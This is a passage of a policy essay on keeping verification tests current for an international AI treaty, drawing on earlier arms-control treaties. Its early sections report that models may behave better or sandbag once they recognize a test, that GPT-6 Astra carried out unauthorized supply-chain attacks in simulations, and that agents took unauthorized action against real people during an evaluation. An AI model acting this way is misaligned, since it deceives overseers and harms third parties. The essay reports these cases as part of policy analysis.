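Anthropic's hacking tests were also saturated. The model solved nearly every task in one of them when given 30 attempts at each, and the company concluded that it could no longer use its existing tests to track progress. Its biology test, which measured how much the model helped human experts, was more useful. Participants made slightly more critical errors than with the previous model, and their laboratory plans still would not have worked. Trials with people are slow and expensive, but they may stay useful longer than sets of questions. Even so, Anthropic expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next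 level of danger.

OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. Before the release, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached it.

### Models that recognize a test

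A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this effect by suppressing the internal activity that represents being evaluated. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. The model may therefore be a little easier to misuse in practice than its test results suggest.

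Mowshowitz agrees that the effect was small, but he expects recognition to become harder to detect as models stop mentioning it in their written reasoning. One experiment on one model is weak evidence for how large the effect will become.

A new model could pass a test that its predecessor failed because it recognizes more tests, even if it is no safer in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it believes a situation is real, and in 0.5% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.4%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 98% of the tests, they will measure about 0.6%. If a treaty allowed at most 1%, the older model would fail and the newer one would pass.

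A model that recognizes it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by deliberately doing badly. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or suppress the recognition, as Anthropic did. Suppressing it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company might refuse to give foreign inspectors unless the treaty obliged it to.

### Tests of conduct

Tests of conduct measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats or exceeds its instructions, and they go out of date differently from tests of ability. Once one model can break into a network, later models usually can too, though AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Conduct shows no such steady trend. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier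 models did. An old result is therefore a poor guide to a new model's conduct, even when the test is still sound.

A model that gets a perfect score in a conduct test may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. As models gain abilities, they can also misbehave in ways that older tests did not cover. A chatbot that could only answer questions could not tamper with a supplier's software, so testers had no reason to check whether it would.

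More capable models can make testing unsafe. AISI used to give models open access to the internet in some hacking tests, with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in one routine test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations. A protocol fixed at signature would keep access rules that were sensible for a weak model but can become dangerous for a stronger one.

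### Secret and renewable tests

If an interim AI body kept its tasks secret, developers could not train on them, deliberately or by accident, but models would still get better. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private, too few to settle the question. Models solved Zero Energy immediately, even though it had not been used before.

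Test questions are also hard to keep secret during testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic required users of this model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so an independent tester would have handed over the questions. The company's filters also refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A treaty would need rules giving inspectors access to the full model on computers the developer could not read.

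Governments would also object to secret tests, because a state whose company had failed one would want to see the questions. The questions would probably leak if every signatory could see them. The test-ban commission avoids this problem because it can show its software to every signatory without making explosions harder to detect.

Renewing the tasks deals with both leaks and saturation but takes a lot of work. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, while running GPT-6.2 Astra on it 12 times cost about $2,000 at the median price. If each new range lasted eight months, an interim body would need about six in a row to cover a lag as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets of tasks, which distinguish better between similar models, and rules set in advance for retiring a test.

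Scores on a new test also cannot be compared directly with scores on the old one. If a model scores 40% on this year's test and its predecessor scored 60% on last year's, the scores do not show which is more capable. The interim body could keep several older models and run them on every new test as a fixed reference. Open-weight models would suit this because every state could run its own copy. But if a reference model scores zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, its score does not show how much harder the new test is. The body would then need overlapping tests of intermediate difficulty.

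### Open-ended tests and fixed procedures

Some tests have no answer key that could leak, such as those from the security company Irregular, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the "Elite" level, so that level still leaves room to measure progress.

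Irregular's difficulty levels are less reliable as a scale, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Tests on real software are also hard to repeat, because once a model finds a flaw, the software's maker should repair it. A second government testing the same model a year later would have to use different software.

Negotiators could specify a procedure for choosing the tasks and token budget, rather than the tasks and budget themselves. The protocol might require testers to increase the budget until the score stopped rising, use the best scaffold available and replace any test that the leading models had beaten. AISI is already trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which more computing does not reveal that a model can do harder tasks. Rules like these should last much longer than a fixed number of tokens or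 list of questions, but they leave more to the testers' judgement, and a government that disliked a result could argue that the testers had stopped too early or tried too hard.

Two governments could follow the same procedure and still get different scores because they would build different scaffolds. The scaffold alone accounts for the seven-percentage-point difference between the two scores for GPT-5.2-Codex. Small choices add up even with a public test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, and its scores from before and after a substantial scaffold upgrade in February 2026 are not strictly comparable.

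Governments can avoid some of these disputes by testing together. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly examined a Chinese company's new model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The company planned to publish the model's weights within 11 days of its release, after which nobody could have recalled it, so rival governments would have had little time to argue about the method.

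An interim body could also test each model twice, once under the original limits and once with the best current methods. The first test would keep results comparable over time, and the second would be used to judge danger. Adding the first test would take little extra computing, since the original limits are small. But negotiators would have to specify that the second result determines compliance, because a company that passed the original test would otherwise have a good legal argument that it had done all the treaty required.

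## Ways of keeping a verification design current, and what they cost

Several older treaties have faced the same conflict between the verification method in the text and the best one available. Governments sometimes updated the method before the treaty entered into force and sometimes years afterwards. In one case, approving duct tape took twelve years.

### Renegotiating before ratification: the Threshold Test Ban

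Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. Each side was to check compliance by "national technical means", which mostly meant seismometers outside the other's territory. The strength of the seismic waves depends partly on the rock, so American estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain. In the 1980s the Reagan administration concluded that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit.

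In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol, and on 11 December they brought the treaty into force. The protocol let each side measure the other's explosions at the test site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The measuring team would put cables down a hole near the explosive and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave travelled along them. It could also record the test at agreed seismic stations inside the testing country.

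Negotiators kept the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons and replaced only the means of checking it. They also gave each side a way to improve its remote measurements. If a planned test had an unusual layout, the verifying side could demand a second, standard test. It could then measure the standard test directly and compare the result with its seismic estimates for both tests. In years with few large tests, it could measure some smaller ones.

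The new rights came too late for American teams to use them on a Soviet explosion. They covered only tests held at least 200 days after entry into force, which meant from the end of June 1991, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. Soviet and then Russian teams could still measure American tests until those stopped in 1992.

The treaty has no organization of its own, so the two governments had to do the work and pay for it themselves. An AI agreement between only the United States and China could likewise sign the limit first and add a new verification protocol before ratification. If the agreement had nearly 200 signatories, far more governments would have to agree to replace the protocol, and any of them could use the occasion to reopen the limit.

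### Expiry dates and new cameras: Open Skies

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The treaty limits how much detail the cameras can show and leaves many technical rules to a commission of all the members, which decides by consensus. The commission could start work before the treaty entered into force, and by 1994 it had a method for testing infrared sensors.

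Members then neglected this power for years. According to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the commission's sensor group met in 1997 and not again until February 2005, three years after the treaty entered into force. The aircraft then still used black-and-white film in cameras with 1960s technology, and nobody had certified an infrared or radar system, although the treaty allows both.

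When the group met again, its decisions on video, infrared and recording media were due to expire at the end of 2005. Its new rules allowed DVDs and hard drives, which made storage more than a thousand times cheaper. A Polish professor's idea during a flight trial in Turkey cut the cost of infrared test targets to a tenth. Meanwhile, Kodak announced that two of the three film types it made for Open Skies were no longer available.

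Digital sensors first appeared in the commission's documents in 2007, as Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* notes. The sensor group invited seven camera manufacturers to present their products, shared images from test flights and practised the procedures before writing them into rules. The commission adopted the rules for digital cameras in May 2010.

Each country then had to buy the cameras and get them certified. Russia carried out about 300 flight and ground tests over three years, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, says a Russian aircraft with digital cameras was certified in 2014, 22 years after the treaty opened for signature.

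The American upgrade was supposed to take three years. The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* gives a revised completion date of February 2021 and an estimated cost of $43.9 million. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, three months before the upgrade was due, and Russia left a year later.

An interim AI body could usefully copy the expiry dates. If each chip definition or test suite expired after 18 months, members would have to review it even if nobody had complained. But if they failed to agree, they could be left with no rule at all. To avoid this, the body could keep the old rule in use after its expiry date and mark every result obtained under it as provisional.

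### Revising the test while ships wait: ballast water

Ships take on ballast water in one port and often discharge it in another, along with living organisms that can damage the new habitat. In 2004, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a convention that limits how many viable organisms may remain in the water after treatment. The convention entered into force more than thirteen years later, on 8 September 2017.

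The convention sets the limit on organisms, but separate IMO guidelines describe how governments should test a treatment system before approving it. By 2014 shipowners and many states seriously doubted that these tests were adequate, according to a paper submitted to the IMO. An owner could buy an approved system in good faith, fail an inspection in port and be punished.

The IMO's environment committee responded that year with a resolution to help bring the convention into force. According to ICS's *Clarification of resolution MEPC.253(67)* (2015), the committee ordered an immediate review of the guidelines and said owners who had already installed approved systems should not be penalized. During a trial period, ports were also not to detain ships or apply criminal sanctions on the basis of water samples. Seatrade Maritime reported that the committee had agreed in principle to accept first-generation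 systems for the life of the ship.

The committee adopted stricter guidelines in 2016, two years after ordering the review. IMO's *Status and Update on the BWM Convention Following MEPC 70* lists the changes, which include testing independent of the manufacturer, tests in water of three salinities and at a range of temperatures, and checks on whether organisms grow back. In 2017 the committee agreed to give many ships more time to install a system, partly because the new guidelines were so new (IBIA's *Industry gets more time to comply with IMO’s ballast water management regulation*). The last ships had until September 2024, twenty years after the convention's adoption.

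The IMO could act before entry into force because its environment committee already existed and the guidelines needed no ratification. Shipowners paid for the equipment, and protecting them leaves the sea less protected, since some ships may use weaker systems for decades. The committee is still revising the rules, and its *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty Fourth Session* includes a draft of a completely revised annex.

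In this case a better test was meant to encourage ratification, because governments were reluctant to join while their shipowners might buy the wrong equipment. An interim AI body that asked companies to install monitoring devices early would face similar reluctance and could offer similar protection. That protection would do much less harm than it did at sea, because new chips quickly come to supply most of the computing power, so outdated devices on old chips would soon matter little.

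Models need a different rule because users could find new ways to draw out a model's abilities after it passed an early test. If that test gave the model permanent approval, nobody would test it again. The body could promise not to punish the company for having released the model, but still require a new test.

### A short wait and a budget in two parts: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention started work in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the convention opened for signature (Stock, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). Hungary deposited the 65th and last required ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later (OPCW).

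Because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not name the states that had to ratify it, it could enter into force without some important ones. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, ratified only in November 1997, after the convention had taken effect. The US Senate approved it five days before entry into force, under pressure to decide before other states set up the organization without the United States. A fixed starting date can therefore bring in hesitant governments. But it is risky, and would be riskier for AI, because companies in a country that stayed out could keep training models.

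The commission had to prepare without knowing when the treaty would enter into force, so it divided its budget in two. The first part paid for continuing work and a staff of 123. The second would start only at the 65th ratification, 180 days before entry into force. OPCW's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) shows that members had planned for that ratification to come as early as July 1994. When it came, the authorized staff rose to 229, and 148 trainee inspectors began their courses in January 1997.

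The two parts came to 145.9 million Dutch guilders, or roughly $80 million at the exchange rates of the time. That is less than the test-ban commission now spends in a year, mainly because the convention relies on visiting inspectors rather than a global network of sensors. Signatories were supposed to cover the cost, but two weeks before entry into force, 97 states still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders for the second part, 37% of its budget.

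The commission took all its decisions by consensus and left much undecided. It had bought about 15,000 items of equipment but could not agree on the list of equipment that inspectors were allowed to use. According to *The CWC Paris Resolution* (Feakes and Kenyon, 2000), the commission finished ten of the 23 drafts it was supposed to prepare. It had also identified 46 other issues, which left about 60 unresolved.

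The first conference of member states approved an equipment list on 23 May 1997, less than a month after entry into force, and inspections began in June, although some questions were still unsettled. Feakes and Kenyon found that once states had practical experience, they could quite easily settle some questions that diplomats had discussed for years without agreement. Kenyon had headed the commission's secretariat, so he had some interest in a favorable verdict, but inspectors did carry out about 1,300 inspections by the end of 2002 (OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003)).

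Keeping the equipment list up to date proved harder than starting it. In October 1998 the OPCW secretariat asked for additions based on a year of inspections, in its *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998). Inspectors wanted duct tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits, sun hats, and lamps that left both hands free. They also asked for digital cameras, because developing film from a contaminated site was slow and might expose a host's secrets. A weight limit of four kilograms for a laptop and printer together ruled out laser printers.

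States approved duct tape, hats and lamps as inspection equipment on 30 November 2010, when they adopted OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010). Some changes had gone through earlier, including digital versions of the instant camera in 2008. The general revision of the list took more than two and a half years after a conference requested it in April 2008. It went through the scientific advisory board, the secretariat, written comments from governments and the Executive Council before the full conference adopted it.

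Inspectors can now start using new equipment much sooner. A notice from OPCW (2024) gives governments 30 days' warning before inspectors use newly acquired equipment, presumably because it meets specifications that states have already approved. An interim AI body should likewise specify what a tool must do and let its staff choose the product.

The body could also copy the two-part budget and leave some procedures to be worked out during inspections, but it would have to choose those procedures carefully. The basic chemistry of nerve agents hardly changed between 1993 and 1997, so inspectors came back to much the same questions. Four years of AI development would probably change the questions inspectors need to answer.

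### Letting a technical body change the numbers

Governments can also agree in advance that a list or number may change without new ratifications. They have done so in quite different ways.

| Rule | What can change | Who decides | Check on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Schedules (lists of chemicals that states must declare) | Member states, by not objecting; otherwise their conference | Any member can force a conference decision |
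| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Size and timing of cuts in gases already covered | Meeting of the parties, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails | Both richer and developing countries must also support the change by majority |
| EU AI Act | The compute threshold, among other details | European Commission | Parliament or the member states' governments can object or withdraw the power |

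Member states can change the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals by almost the same simplified procedure that negotiators later wrote into the test ban treaty, but for 22 years they made no changes. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents that the schedules did not list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed additions that October, and Russia proposed others. The conference of member states adopted both sets of changes in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

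Novichoks were illegal even before they were listed, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Its schedules mainly determine what states must declare and where inspectors may go, so the outdated list weakened inspection but not the ban. An AI agreement could likewise ban certain dangerous uses or abilities in general terms and use the FLOP threshold only to decide who must report.

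The Montreal Protocol has changed faster. In 1987 governments agreed that developed countries would halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Such adjustments bind every party without ratification, normally from six months after formal notification, but adding a new gas requires a full amendment. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years, and since the early 1990s richer countries have paid into a fund that helps developing countries comply.

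The EU's procedure could be faster still. When the Commission adopts a new compute threshold, Parliament and the governments have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. But the Commission works under a common parliament and court, which a worldwide body for AI would not have.

An interim AI body could borrow the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjusting a number and adding a new kind of obligation. It would also need the power to adjust numbers before the treaty enters into force, whereas all three schemes operate only once the underlying law is in force. Negotiators could grant that power in the separate agreement that sets up the body, and state in the treaty that the number binding on the first day is the one the body last adopted. The body would also need its own experts and a budget for them, as the Montreal Protocol's parties have.

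### Objections to changeable rules

Governments may refuse to ratify a treaty if others can later change its numbers. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against this, since it allows such changes and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. But it was a somewhat easier case, because chemical companies were developing substitutes for the banned gases and governments broadly agreed on which way the numbers should move. With AI, governments may not agree on whether a compute threshold should rise or fall.

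A fixed range could reassure parliaments. They might ratify an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP and a lower limit of 10^24, and let the interim body move the threshold between the two. If the threshold started at the upper limit and followed the compute needed for a given ability, it would reach the lower limit in a little over four years if that compute fell threefold a year, and in two years if it fell tenfold a year.

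A consensus rule can also block an update that nearly everyone wants. In 2018 members of the Open Skies Treaty carried out almost no flights, because Georgia would not accept a quota distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory (BITS, a German research group, 2018). That September the United States delayed certifying a Russian aircraft, saying it needed to consult more experts, then approved it within days (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

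The test-ban commission can already vote on a design change if consensus fails. But if the treaty cannot enter into force without a particular state, the others gain little by outvoting it, because it can decline to ratify. Voting works best against objections from states that want the treaty but dislike one detail.

Staff can sometimes go ahead without a formal decision. Feakes and Kenyon found that after three years, states had formally resolved 12 of the 46 extra issues that the chemical weapons commission identified. The secretariat or the Executive Council had settled another ten in practice, and 24 remained open. Inspections continued, but these informal arrangements depend on goodwill. Under the convention, a state may exclude equipment that does not match the approved list, so a government with something to hide could use an outdated list to obstruct an inspection.

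Frequent revision also makes results hard to compare. Running a few reference models on every new test would help. The 1990 protocol also suggests measuring the same event by two methods. An interim AI body could compare a cheap set of questions with a slow trial involving people, much as the two governments could compare seismic estimates with direct measurements. Using both methods costs more than running one test, but much less than a dispute about whether a country broke the treaty.

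### Early or late design

Suppose a design stays useful for L years and the treaty lag lasts T years. An interim body that designs at signature and keeps its work current will need about

T / L

redesigns before entry into force. Recent lifetimes give a rough idea of L: eight months for AISI's hacking ranges and 18 months for one American definition of an AI chip. The last column uses the 20 years assumed earlier for a test-ban station.

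| Treaty lag | L = 8 months | L = 18 months | L = 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 years 3 months (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 6.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 years 9 months (Open Skies) | 14.6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 years (test ban so far) | 45 | 20 | 1.5 |

The estimate assumes that L stays constant. It leaves out both the work of each redesign, which may take a few hours for changing a number and years for changing a piece of hardware, and the time needed to build the new version. A team that spent five months building each hacking range, as AISI did on its hardest, and had to replace it every eight months would spend more than half its time building replacements.

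Waiting avoids these redesigns, but it only helps if the work can be done between the last required ratification and entry into force, which is 180 days under the test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new set of hacking tests could just about be ready in that time, but a worldwide sensor network would take longer.

How long each part of a verification system takes to build, and how long it stays useful, suggest when to start work on it. Governments should start early on parts that take long to build and stay useful for years, such as a registry of chips or a trained inspectorate. They can leave the final choice of test questions until the last required ratification is expected soon. The hardest parts to plan are those that take long to build but soon become outdated. A secure chip takes at least two years to develop, which is longer than either of the first two American chip definitions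 lasted. Its designers would therefore have to work to a general specification that does not depend on today's products.

An interim body cannot leave all testing to the last six months, because its staff would have had no practice. One compromise, based on the two-part budget of the Chemical Weapons Convention, is that a small team could build a few tests during the wait, accept that most will go out of date, and hire more people once the starting date is known.

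All of this depends on how fast AI advances, and forecasters disagree about that. The AI Futures Project, an American group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

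Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, they calculate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. If the lifetime of a test fell in the same proportion, a test that lasts eight months would last less than five, and a lag as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's would require about eleven redesigns instead of six. That probably overstates the change, because the eight-month figure comes from 2026 and already includes some of the acceleration.

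These forecasts also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 one of the group's forecasters moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred in November. The group warns that the November analysis may contain errors, and its methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Negotiators would be unwise to build a treaty around any one of these dates, but the shift towards earlier dates is a reason to plan for verification designs to become obsolete quickly.

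If the November forecast is right, an ordinary treaty would come too late. If governments agreed on a text in November 2027, at the end of the year that Guterres proposed, and the treaty took another 20 months to enter into force, it would do so in July 2029, well after AI had taken over AI research. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first and governments to make an international agreement afterwards. A pause would also help verification, because tests would stay useful longer if the models stopped improving.

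Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace at which AI changes society, because hospitals, courts and companies adapt slowly. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

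On this view, an agreement that entered into force in 2030 could still prevent much harm. But its tests would become outdated just as quickly, because Kapoor and colleagues expect fast progress in the abilities that tests measure. Slow institutions would also hamper the treaty itself, since AI might soon build a new test range in days while a committee of governments could still take years to approve it. Under either forecast, an interim AI body would therefore need authority to replace its own tests.

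The disagreement matters more for work that takes years. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and nobody pauses, a secure chip ready in 2029 will be too late to influence that change. If the effects come more slowly, or a pause allows more time, the same chip could become the basis of verification. Governments unsure which forecast to believe have a reason to start developing it now and cancel later if necessary, because they cannot recover two lost years.
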